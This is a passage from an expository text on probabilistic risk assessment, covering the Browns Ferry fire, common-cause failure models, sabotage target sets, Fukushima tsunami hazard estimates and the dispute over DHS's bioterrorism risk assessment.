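Most of these figures are based on estimates of repair time. The team thought a crew had about a 50% chance of opening the bypass within an hour. In their model, the chance that the crew hasn't finished halves with each further hour, so it is a quarter after two hours, which they rounded up to 0.3.

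Multiplying the four figures gives 0.003, or about 1 in 300. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years with one such fire, so the team put the frequency of fires at 0.005 per reactor-year. Multiplying this by 0.003 gives about 0.00001 core melts per reactor-year, which they described as 20 percent of the figure from all other causes. Without rounding, it is closer to 30 percent. They concluded that their overall result was still valid after the fire, because the addition was smaller than the uncertainty they had already stated.

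That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. When the team lengthened the typical repair times by half, the result rose to 0.00005 a year, as much as all the other causes combined. When they shortened the times by the same factor, it fell to 0.000002. The frequency of fires is no more certain, since one fire in 200 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 36 reactor-years to one in several thousand. The team said that the analysis applied only to Browns Ferry and called for better data on fires.

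The multiplication also treats the repairs as independent. The team justified this by noting that many staff were at the plant and could work in several places at once. They were also cautious elsewhere, giving no credit for two other ways of cooling the core. But the crews would have been working in the same smoke, with the same burnt cables and unreliable instruments, so the shared cause the team was studying could also have hindered several repairs at once.

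In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), Collins, Levine and colleagues drew lessons from the fire for the NRC. Saul Levine had also run the Reactor Safety Study from day to day. The agency issued fire protection guidelines in 1976 and 1977 and published a binding rule in November 1980, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*.

### Between full independence and full dependence

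Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, concluded from the fire that a common cause can defeat multiple barriers. A flood can also do this, as can a fault in software shared by several redundant controllers. When analysts can identify such a cause in advance, they add it to the PRA as a separate event and determine which equipment it would disable. They also need a general allowance for the shared causes they can't identify, since there are always some.

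Rasmussen's team set bounds on the probability of such failures, in an appendix that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published with the final study. If several failures are independent, the probability that all of them occur is the product of their probabilities. If they depend on each other completely, so that the others always occur when the least likely one does, the probability is that of the least likely one. The true probability normally lies between these bounds. For two trains that each fail 1 time in 100, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.01. Analysts commonly estimate a single value by taking the square root of the product of the two bounds, which here gives 0.001.

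The same technique shows how much the independence of the repairs mattered at Browns Ferry. With full dependence, the chance of a melt given the fire would be 0.06, the smallest figure in the table, and the frequency would be 0.0003 a year. The square-root value is about 0.013, which gives a frequency of about 0.00007 a year. At that frequency, fire would contribute more than everything else in the study combined.

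The team also used bounding to show that they could ignore shared causes in most accident sequences. They treated double and triple failures in the less likely sequences as single failures, which exaggerated their probability, and found that these sequences still contributed little. In the remaining sequences for one of the two reactor designs, only six pairs of systems could fail together, which made the problem look manageable. But the team admitted that they could not be certain they had found every important shared cause, and the fire had just revealed one that was missing from their fault trees.

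### Estimating how many failures share a cause

Bounds a hundredfold apart are not much help to an engineer choosing between designs. The beta-factor model replaces them with an estimate. If q is the probability that one train fails, analysts assume that a fraction β of its failures come from a cause that disables every train in the group, and that the rest are independent. For two trains,

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

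Suppose each of two trains fails with probability q = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures disable both trains. The probability that both fail is then about 0.0011, made up of a shared part of 0.001 and an independent part of 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. With three trains, the independent part falls to 0.009 cubed, or about 0.0000007, but the shared part stays at 0.001.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two trains fail | Three trains fail |
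|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| One tenth | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If failures are independent, a third train makes the loss of cooling a hundred times less likely. When a tenth of failures share a cause, the third train reduces the probability by only about 7 percent. The owner would do better to keep two trains and halve β, perhaps by buying the second pump from another manufacturer or having a different crew maintain it, which would reduce the probability to about 0.0006. The gap grows with the number of components. Ten independent components that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail together 1 time in 100 billion billion, but if 1 percent of their failures share a cause, the figure is 1 in 10,000.

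In this model, a shared cause always disables the whole group, which is too pessimistic for large groups. The multiple Greek letter model adds a second fraction, γ, for how often a cause that disables at least two components also disables a third. If γ is 0.3 in the example above, the probability of losing all three trains falls from 0.0010 to about 0.0003, and the third train looks like a better investment again.

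The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of component failures, which suits the way plants keep records. Suppose the records for a pair of pumps show 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump and 5 disabled both. The alpha factor for double failures is 5/100, or 0.05. The same events include 105 pump failures, 10 of them shared, so β is about 0.095. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) describes the alpha-factor model as one of the standard choices at American plants and notes that the model's formula depends on whether a plant tests its redundant components together or at different times.

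The numbers come from reports of equipment failures, which NRC researchers screen for events in which several components failed from one cause. They enter these events in a database and calculate the parameters for each kind of component and system. One plant rarely has enough shared failures to estimate its own β, so analysts generally pool the records of many plants and assume that the resulting fractions apply to the plant they are studying.

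Before using these fractions, analysts have to decide which components belong in the same group. The NRC defines a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. This grouping works well for a bad batch of relays or a mistake in a maintenance manual. It would not have helped much with Browns Ferry, where the fire disabled different kinds of pumps and valves because their cables ran close together. Analysts therefore have to model fires separately, room by room.

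### An attacker as a fully correlated failure

An attacker who wants to melt the core will try to disable both trains, so it is natural to describe an attack as a common-cause failure with β equal to 1. This improves on multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 because it correctly gives no credit for a third pump installed beside the other two.

Setting β to 1 still understates the danger from a successful attack, because it changes how the failures depend on each other but leaves q the same. The two trains in the invented plant now always fail together, but only 1 time in 100, a figure that comes from generators that don't start and technicians who forget a switch. If an attacker has disabled both trains, the probability that both are out of action is 1.

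Attacks also differ from accidents in their timing. In the accident calculation, core damage requires the trains to be out of action when the grid fails, which happens once in ten years. With full correlation, the core damage frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the grid to fail, because he can bring down the power lines or choose a night when a storm has already done so. The frequency of core damage from attacks then depends only on the rate of successful attacks, which can't be estimated from β.

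An attack can also be worse than a correlated accident because attackers can obstruct repairs. The Browns Ferry fire destroyed equipment but did not stop the operators from improvising, and the estimate of 1 in 300 depends almost entirely on what they could still do in two hours. Attackers who understood this would try to keep the crews away. If they succeeded, each figure in the team's table would move towards 1, and so would the chance of a melt.

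Treating every pump and valve in the plant as fully correlated would overstate what attackers can do. They are few and short of time, guards may interrupt them, and a group that breaks into one building may never reach the next. Their limited reach also changes which equipment should be grouped together in the analysis. Two identical pumps at opposite ends of the site belong together when the concern is a manufacturing defect, but an attacker is more likely to damage a pump and the unrelated valve next to it. Buying the second pump from another manufacturer reduces β for accidents but makes little difference to somebody cutting cables. Putting it in a separate building helps in both cases, although a person may need only a few seconds to cross a gap wide enough to stop a fire.

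### From cut sets to target sets

Security analysts can keep the fault tree but drop the frequencies, which cause most of the trouble. Each minimal cut set then becomes a candidate target set. The analysts remove combinations that nobody could cause deliberately and add any deliberate acts that the PRA left out.

The invented plant has nine minimal cut sets, each made up of one failure in train A and one in train B: a failed generator, a failed pump, or a system left switched off. In the PRA, the most frequent set occurs 36 times as often as the least frequent. For a saboteur, any of the nine is enough, however rarely it happens by accident. If the owner made both generators perfectly reliable, the core damage frequency would fall by 84 percent, from 0.00001 to 0.0000016 a year. If the owner instead made both generators impossible to attack, a saboteur could still use four of the nine combinations.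 To block all nine, the owner has to protect every vulnerable part of one train. Partial protection reduces the risk of accidents roughly in proportion to the failures it prevents, but it may achieve very little against an attacker who knows the plant.

The next step is to replace each piece of equipment with its location. If all the vulnerable parts of train A are in one building and those of train B are in another, the nine combinations reduce to a single pair of buildings. If the control cables for both trains pass through one room, as they did at Browns Ferry, that room alone is a complete target set. The vital area studies that Andrews and colleagues used in their ranking were lists of this kind. The models behind them covered combinations that could cause any release of radioactive material, with little distinction between large and small releases.

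A security analyst cannot use some of the shortcuts in a PRA. Rasmussen's team began with about 130,000 possible accident sequences and cut these to about 650 by removing those that made no physical sense, for instance because one failure already made the next irrelevant. This step is just as valid for sabotage. The team then cut the 650 to 78 by dropping sequences that led to much the same release as others but were far less likely. A security analyst has to restore these, because failures that are unlikely to occur together by accident may be easy to cause deliberately. The team argued that "what if" questions outside its event trees were not worth considering, but added in a footnote that this did not apply to external forces or sabotage.

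The same problem arises with the pool where a plant stores its spent fuel. Just after refuelling, the pool contains about 16 percent as much radioactivity as the core. The team gave it little weight, partly because any release would be small compared with a core melt and partly because an accident there was about a hundred times less likely. Only the first reason still matters to a security analyst, because the second is based on how often the pool's equipment fails by accident.

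Without frequencies, security analysts have to rank target sets by how much work an attacker would need to do, for example, how many places the attacker would have to reach and how long each would take.

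## Fukushima and the frequency of rare natural hazards

An earthquake or flood can disable many systems at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry did, but it does not choose them as an attacker would. Analysts therefore try to estimate how often such events occur, even when the worst come centuries apart. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that arrived.

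On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast cut all the plant's lines to the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started. A series of waves flooded the site about 45 minutes later. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes how the water destroyed the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators, so that 11 of the 12 in service failed. The water also disabled the batteries of two reactors and the equipment for connecting power from outside. Over the next three days all three reactors lost their cooling and their fuel melted.

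### The height of the expected wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. TEPCO's engineers calculated the height of the worst tsunami several times.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Simulations of past earthquakes, by a standard method | 5.4 to 5.7 m |
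| 2008 | An earthquake source from a government forecast | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the shore |
| 2008 | A reconstruction of the earthquake of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m at the shore |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 5.4 to 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m at the shore, 14 to 15 m over much of the site |

In its original application, TEPCO used the height that the 1960 tsunami had reached on the Fukushima coast, 3.122 metres, as the design tsunami height. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) criticises the last digit as false precision. The site was a bluff about 30 metres high. TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres, which put the buildings closer to bedrock and made it easier to land equipment and pump seawater. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres.

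In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers select the worst historical tsunamis for a site, simulate the earthquakes that caused them, and vary details such as the angle of the fault to find the highest water level. TEPCO applied the method voluntarily and calculated a maximum of 5.7 metres. TEPCO then raised pumps and made buildings more watertight, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline written after the accident. NISA neither reviewed the calculation nor updated the licence.

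The two calculations of 2008 gave much higher waves. Acton and Hibbs report a run-up, the height water reaches as it climbs a slope, of over 15 metres. They link it to the earthquake of 869, but the usually quoted figure of 15.7 metres comes from the calculation based on the government forecast. TEPCO doubted both results. Nobody had recorded a tsunami from the stretch of the ocean trench off Fukushima, so there was no accepted model of an earthquake there. The company asked the civil engineers' society to study the question and kept its defences at about 6 metres in the meantime. It reported the simulations to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

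TEPCO and NISA also knew how a high wave could damage the plant. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, NISA and the power companies held a study group, whose August 2006 paper considered a 14-metre tsunami at Fukushima. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) quotes the paper's finding that seawater could enter the turbine buildings and disable the power equipment.

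### How analysts build a hazard curve

The 2002 method gives a tsunami height but not how often tsunamis will exceed it. To find how often the sea will rise above 5.7 or 10 metres, an engineer needs a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of tsunamis higher than each possible height. Analysts had long drawn such curves for earthquakes but rarely for tsunamis, according to a 2006 conference abstract by Annaka, Satake and colleagues, *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*.

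The analyst first lists the earthquake sources that could send a wave to the site and estimates how often each one produces an earthquake. A computer model then gives the height of the resulting wave, with some scatter, because earthquakes of the same size do not all produce the same wave and the model has errors of its own. The frequency of waves higher than h is the sum over all the sources:

λ(h) = Σ νᵢ × P(H > h, given an earthquake at source i)

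where νᵢ is the yearly frequency of earthquakes at source i and H is the height of the wave at the site.

In an invented example, a nuclear plant stands on a coast 10 metres above the sea. Ordinary large earthquakes happen offshore once in 50 years, and 1 in 1,000 of them sends a wave over 10 metres, which gives a frequency of 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002 a year. Giant earthquakes happen once in 1,000 years, and 40 percent of these send a wave that high, which adds 0.0004 a year. The total frequency of waves over 10 metres is 0.00042 a year, and nearly all of it comes from giant earthquakes. An analyst who left them out would get a frequency 21 times too low, however carefully he had modelled the ordinary ones.

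Experts may disagree about whether a giant earthquake can happen on this coast. Analysts represent such disagreements in a logic tree, a diagram that branches at each disputed assumption. They weight each branch by how credible they or a panel of experts find it, and calculate a separate curve for each path through the tree. The mean frequency depends heavily on the weights.

| Weight on the giant earthquake | Mean frequency of a wave over 10 m, per year | Average interval |
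|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| 10 percent | 0.00006 | 17,000 years |
| 50 percent | 0.00022 | 4,500 years |
| 100 percent | 0.00042 | 2,400 years |

If the analyst reports the median curve instead of the mean, a giant earthquake given a weight of 10 percent does not change the result, because the median reflects the majority view.

The length of the record matters too. Suppose the experts give a 50 percent weight to the hypothesis that a giant tsunami happens once in 1,000 years, then find none in 400 years of local chronicles. Even if the hypothesis is true, there is a 67 percent chance of seeing none in 400 years, so by Bayes' theorem the weight falls only to 40 percent. A 3,000-year record with no giant tsunami would lower it to about 5 percent.

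### The curve of 2006 and the earthquake it had to cover

TEPCO engineers published an analysis of this kind in July 2006. In *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, Takeda, Annaka and colleagues (2006) argued that engineers should study waves above the design height because that height is uncertain and a tsunami may exceed it. They wanted to use the curves in a PRA, but the parts of the PRA that would estimate whether equipment survives the water, and what happens to the plant if it doesn't, were still under development. The company described the work as a trial and did not use the curve to set the plant's defences.

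Other people have misquoted the result. At a conference in March 2012, the risk analyst Woody Epstein showed a slide that attributed to TEPCO's study a probability of about 1 in 400 a year for a tsunami over 5.7 metres at Fukushima. He later retracted the figure. The curve on the slide was for Yamada, a town much further north, where narrow bays make the waves higher. A claim that TEPCO had found a 10 percent chance of a tsunami over 6 metres within 50 years may have the same origin, since 1 in 400 a year comes to about 12 percent over 50 years.

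*Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (National Research Council, 2014) reports that Japan's official 2009 national hazard map divided the north-east into five earthquake zones and assigned probabilities from historical data. For the region where the 2011 earthquake struck, the map gave a 60 to 70 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7 within 20 years. Its makers had not considered that one earthquake could rupture several zones, and better statistics within their model could not have fixed that omission. In 2011 the fault ruptured across several zones for about 500 kilometres, causing a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which releases roughly 90 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.7.

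After the accident, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012, tested how much the choice of sources matters. Its researchers calculated the hazard off Fukushima as of the day before the earthquake, using an older source model and a newer one. With the newer model, the frequency of a wave as high as the one in 2011 was about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly a thousand times higher than with the older one. The test shows that an error in the list of sources can change the estimated frequency by much more than the factor of two or three that usually separates careful estimates of pump failures. The researchers built the newer model after the tsunami, so the test does not show what an analyst would have calculated in 2010.

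### The deposits of the 869 tsunami

A large tsunami leaves a layer of sand and mud far inland, so geologists can extend the record of tsunamis well beyond written history. They have found several of these layers in the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, the latest from the Jogan tsunami of 869. In *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, Epstein (2011) used three studies of these layers to derive a frequency of one large tsunami every 800 to 1,100 years. The National Research Council reports that the 2011 tsunami flooded about as much of the plain as the Jogan tsunami, though the coastline has changed since 869.

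An event that happens once in 1,000 years on average has about a 4 percent chance of happening during the 40-year life of a plant:

1 − e^(−40/1000) = 0.039

A frequency of 0.001 a year is high for a PRA. If a tsunami of this size always melted the core, it would add that much to the core damage frequency, which is 20 times the median that Siu and colleagues found for American reactors from all causes. The tsunami would also threaten every reactor on the site on the same day.

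TEPCO had some reason to hesitate. The layers were in the Sendai plain, not at Fukushima, and seismologists said they needed more surveys to determine the source of the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO's survey between November 2009 and March 2010 found no Jogan deposits in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite another account in which the survey did find deposits north of the plant, up to 4 metres above sea level, but TEPCO dismissed them as unimportant.

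The missing deposits were weak evidence. A seismologist on the official investigation pointed out that a high cliff had stood at the site, so there would have been no great flood to leave deposits. TEPCO had since removed the cliff, so a wave that had broken against it in 869 would now run over the plant.

The Jogan earthquake was also known before the Fukushima accident. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found it listed in a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis, which estimated its magnitude at 8.6 and drew on 19 earlier studies.

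### Whether the method failed or people ignored the evidence

The seismologist Robert Geller blamed the method and argued in 2011, in a passage Epstein quotes, that Japan should discard its hazard maps. Every earthquake that had killed ten or more people since 1979 had struck a place assigned a relatively low probability on those maps. He thought seismologists could not reliably distinguish the risk in one part of Japan from that in another, and that the government should tell people everywhere to prepare for the unexpected.

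In July 2012, by contrast, Japan's parliamentary investigation commission described the accident as man-made and held that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. Acton and Hibbs largely agree. They blame TEPCO and NISA for neglecting the sediment layers, for inadequate modelling, and for failing to follow up the 2008 simulations. They are more cautious about prediction, writing only that better practice "might" have revealed the scale of the danger. They are more confident that higher or watertight rooms for the generators and batteries, and better protection for the seawater pumps, could have prevented a major accident even if nobody had forecast the tsunami's height correctly.

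A commentary from the Rising Powers Initiative partly defends the Japanese authorities. It describes the evidence before 2011 as inconclusive and questions whether Japan was clearly more negligent than other countries, since dozens of American plants also face hazards greater than they were designed to withstand. A 2008 NRC statement that Japanese methods for assessing tsunamis were among the most advanced in the world lends support to this view.

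The evidence favours the commission's explanation, with one correction relevant to the comparison with sabotage. TEPCO used a bounding approach, building its defences against a chosen worst case of 5.7 metres rather than relying on a low frequency that turned out to be wrong. The hazard curve was a side project. The accident therefore counts against fixed worst cases at least as much as against frequencies, because the plant had little protection once the water rose above the chosen limit.

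### The higher ground at Onagawa

The Onagawa plant was the closest to the earthquake, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high, similar to the one at Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa's three reactors all shut down safely. One line to the grid survived. Flooding stopped two generators, but others kept running.

The first estimate by Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric Power, was close to TEPCO's. In 1968 its committee interviewed local people and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the highest wave at the site would be about 3 metres. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at Onagawa it did not know, and it put the plant at 14.8 metres. The company's estimate rose to 9.1 metres in a later study and to 13.6 metres in 2002, when the company used the same published method as TEPCO.

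Onagawa came closer to serious flooding than the outcome suggests. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the water, and some seawater still reached a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit. When the committee chose a site height of 14.8 metres in 1968, it had no estimate of tsunami frequency to justify it. It allowed a large margin because it knew its knowledge was limited, and that margin protected the plant better than TEPCO's approach of fitting the design closely to the historical records.

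### The court rulings on foreseeability

In March 2017 a court in Maebashi held that both TEPCO and the state could have foreseen the tsunami. Other courts were divided on the question. In June 2022 the Supreme Court decided, with one judge dissenting, that the state was not liable to evacuees, but it did not settle whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a wider range of directions.

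A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The court found that the government forecast was credible enough to act on and that watertight doors and rooms could have prevented the accident. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025 because it did not accept that the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami. In the criminal case, a court acquitted three former executives in 2019, and the Supreme Court made the acquittal final in March 2025 for the two who were still alive.

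Engineers can accept the rulings and still consider the accident preventable. The 2019 court treated a shutdown as the only sure way to have prevented the accident, and found the evidence too weak to oblige the executives to order one. An engineer could still think that a 4 percent chance of losing the plant justified moving some generators uphill.

### What the accident did to PRA

Siu and colleagues wrote their 2016 guide for the NRC to answer two complaints that followed Fukushima. Critics said that PRAs gave much lower accident frequencies than a simple count of accidents worldwide suggested, and that no PRA had predicted the accident. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, started the project in 2013 because he thought the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of PRA.

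The estimated accident rate depends on how accidents are counted. Acton and Hibbs put the record at one major release every 7,500 reactor-years, treating Chernobyl and Fukushima as two accidents. Counting the four reactors involved instead gives one every 3,750 reactor-years. However, the usual formula assumes independent events, and the three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent because the same tsunami caused them.

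His answer to the second complaint is less convincing, because a PRA, though not a forecast, can only cover the sequences on its list. Epstein pointed to two Californian coastal plants whose PRAs had no event for a tsunami higher than the defences, so an accident like Fukushima could not have appeared in their results at any frequency. Analysts also usually studied one reactor at a time and modelled only the first 24 hours.

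Regulators responded by asking for better hazard estimates and for equipment that would help if the estimates were wrong. In March 2012 the NRC told American plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. It also ordered them to prepare for a long loss of power from an extreme event of any size, using portable pumps and generators and more equipment from off-site. The order did not depend on showing that such an event was likely. Japan's 2013 rules require each plant to set a design tsunami larger than any on record there, protect key buildings from flooding, and keep mobile power supplies. Operators also calculate how often a tsunami would exceed the design height, but only to check that height, not to set it.

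Lin (2014), in *Insights from the Analyses of Other External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains why likelihood estimates and fixed criteria have to be used together. Defending a plant against every imaginable wave would cost too much, so analysts have to consider how likely the large ones are. But estimates for events larger than any in the record may be too uncertain to rely on, and some hazards have no usable record, so fixed criteria remain necessary.

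### The sea does not study the sea wall

The tsunami estimates for Fukushima were wrong by more than most estimates of equipment failure, and for a while they were probably no better than a guess about terrorists would have been. But they could still be improved more easily than estimates of attack, because geologists can dig up another thousand years of sediment, and the earthquakes that left it followed the same physics as the next one. Regulators can also compare their hazard estimates with actual events. Acton and Hibbs list four other plants where a flood or an earthquake exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand between 1999 and 2011, all of which shut down safely. These cases are useful warnings about the design values of similar plants.

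Building a higher sea wall also does not change how often large waves occur. If TEPCO had raised its defences from 6 to 15 metres in 2009, its engineers could have estimated the benefit from the same hazard curve, though the estimate would have included the curve's errors. An attacker might have responded to the higher wall by looking for a way round it.

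## The US bioterrorism assessment and the dispute over attack probabilities

The fullest argument over whether analysts can estimate the risk from an intelligent attacker arose from an assessment of biological weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could avoid the question by telling every plant owner how strong an attack to prepare for. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), formed from 22 agencies after the September 2001 attacks, had to protect a whole country on a limited budget. To choose between a vaccine for anthrax and one for smallpox, it needed a way to compare the two threats.

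A presidential directive of April 2004 required the department to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending. According to Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Congress had also urged the department to work with the national laboratories, which proposed PRA. Gerald Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School, and Tony Cox, a risk consultant, were among the method's sharpest critics.

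Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, did the assessment. In slides from August 2006 that DHS (2008) attached to a reply to its critics, Battelle's Richard Denning called the method a direct extension of PRA for nuclear plants. He thought the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was generally straightforward, except that Battelle had no use for fault trees. Battelle had no single plant to draw one for, so it kept the event tree and the frequencies but went without fault trees, the part of a PRA that is most useful against sabotage.

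### An event tree for terrorists

DHS completed the assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October, according to an interim review by the National Academies. The assessment covered 28 agents: 27 natural pathogens and one engineered strain of anthrax that resists several drugs.

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes the event tree, which had 17 stages, roughly in the order in which an attack would unfold. The first four stages covered four possible rates of attack, eight kinds of target (such as a large open building or the food supply), the 28 agents and nine ways of spreading them, which makes 4 × 8 × 28 × 9, or 8,064, paths. Later stages covered how the terrorists obtained, produced and transported the agent, and whether the authorities stopped them. The full tree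 could have about a billion paths, although many ended early in a failed or intercepted attack.

Experts gave a range of probabilities for each outcome at every branch. They estimated the chance that terrorists would choose a certain agent in the same way as the chance that a sensor would detect it. For each agent, a computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges, multiplied them along the paths and combined the results with estimates of deaths. Given the use of a particular agent, a typical path might have a probability of one in ten billion and result in tens of thousands of deaths. The analysts added up the results for each agent and rescaled them so that the averages for all 28 agents summed to 1. The main product was a chart ranking the agents by these rescaled figures.

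### What the reviewers found

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised the assessment for mathematical mistakes that had corrupted its results and for models far more detailed than the data could support. It advised DHS to correct these problems before basing decisions on the assessment.

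The committee's central objection was that Battelle had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. It argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis, whereas Battelle had made it an input. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than previously thought, the expected deaths from that agent would rise in Battelle's model, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay at the experts' estimate. Keeping the probability fixed is right for a pump, because a pump does not become more likely to fail when its failure would do more damage.

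Experts could in principle account for the terrorists' reasoning in their probability estimates, but only by thinking through the whole decision across thousands of conditional probabilities. The committee saw no evidence that anyone had done this. It also pointed out that fixed probabilities do not suit opponents who can watch American defences and change their plans.

Five committee members wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that, before September 2001, experts using this method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, they wrote, and the analysts would have dismissed the risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, because any detailed scenario has a small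 probability, which is why a PRA adds the scenarios together. The estimate for one target is too low only if the experts have missed a reason for the terrorists to prefer it.

Some of the assessment's faults had nothing to do with the terrorists' intelligence. The committee imagined a cheap germ detector that, together with rapid quarantine, cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level. Because the totals would all fall in the same proportion, the rescaled figures used to rank the agents would not change, so they can't show whether a defence that works against every agent is worth buying.

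The formula for repeated attacks was also wrong. Suppose a group has succeeded once and goes on attacking, with a probability λ of evading the authorities each time. The expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 if λ is 0.9. The DHS report used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which gives 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, Battelle replaced this with 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91.

Even the correct formula assumes that one attack does not change the chances of the next. The committee thought this unrealistic, given how much the United States had changed its defences after 2001. It expected any detected attack, even a failed one, to make the probabilities in the tree out of date, including the constant Poisson rate at the start. It recommended removing repeated attacks and attack frequency from the model, which would then estimate conditional risk, the expected harm if an attack takes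 place.

### The defence of attack probabilities

DHS objected to the committee's draft. In May 2008 Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a professor at the University of Southern California, wrote to the president of the National Academies in a letter that DHS published. They enclosed a technical note defending PRA for terrorism and reported a poll of seven experts. Five, including John Garrick of Kaplan and Garrick, agreed with them that PRA and event trees were useful for this purpose. The other two had reservations about relying on PRA alone, but wanted to add other methods rather than replace it. Because not all seven knew the DHS assessment, the questions were about PRA in general, so the answers are not evidence that Battelle had applied it well.

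Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors made the same case in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They favoured a formula that was already common in terrorism research:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The threat is the probability of an attack, the vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it takes place, and the consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose a port has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a successful one would kill 2,000 people. The risk is then one expected death a year, and a barrier that halves the vulnerability would save one life every two years on average. A government could compare that figure with the number of lives the same money would save if spent on making a dangerous road safer.

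Ezell and colleagues knew that terrorists adapt, but they argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a pump or a terrorist, so there is "no fundamental difference" between the two. The analyst estimates the probabilities from current defences and whatever is known about the terrorists' motives and abilities, and estimates them again if the defences change. Von Winterfeldt had done this in a study of whether to protect airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, where he expected the protection to deter terrorists from using such missiles. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also argued that experts can often say which of two attacks is more likely even if they can't give a good probability for either. Most would agree, for instance, that an attack with radioactive material is more likely than one with a nuclear bomb, because it is easier to carry out.

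On Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability, an analyst can always give a number, but that number may not help anyone choose a defence. Before it spends the money, the department has to know how far terrorists will shift to other targets in response, and the baseline probabilities do not contain that information.

### Rankings that change the attack

Brown and Cox asked what would happen if terrorists read the assessment. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the list might avoid the top two, because the defenders have probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. If he then chose the third, the ranking would be wrong because he had read it.

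A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't trust his own judgement might carry out whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts' first choice would then be correct even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

In both cases, the attacker has to know the ranking, and DHS had classified its report as secret. But defences are harder to hide than a report, and an attacker who finds out which cities have new detectors can guess roughly what the defenders were worried about.

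In Brown and Cox's next example, which doesn't depend on a leak, an attacker watches a target and strikes only on a day when his chance of success is at least p. Suppose, for illustration, that his chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If he attacks on the first day, he succeeds half the time. If he holds out for p, he waits 1/(1 − p) days on average and succeeds with probability (1 + p)/2. When p is 0.9, he waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time.

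The target and its guards are the same in both cases, but the vulnerability in the formula is 0.5 for the impatient attacker and 0.95 for the patient one. Vulnerability therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target, and an engineer can't measure it by inspecting the fences and locks. It is also tied to the threat, since a patient attacker strikes less often but is more likely to succeed. An analyst who estimates threat and vulnerability separately and then multiplies them will miss this connection.

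### An attacker who does research

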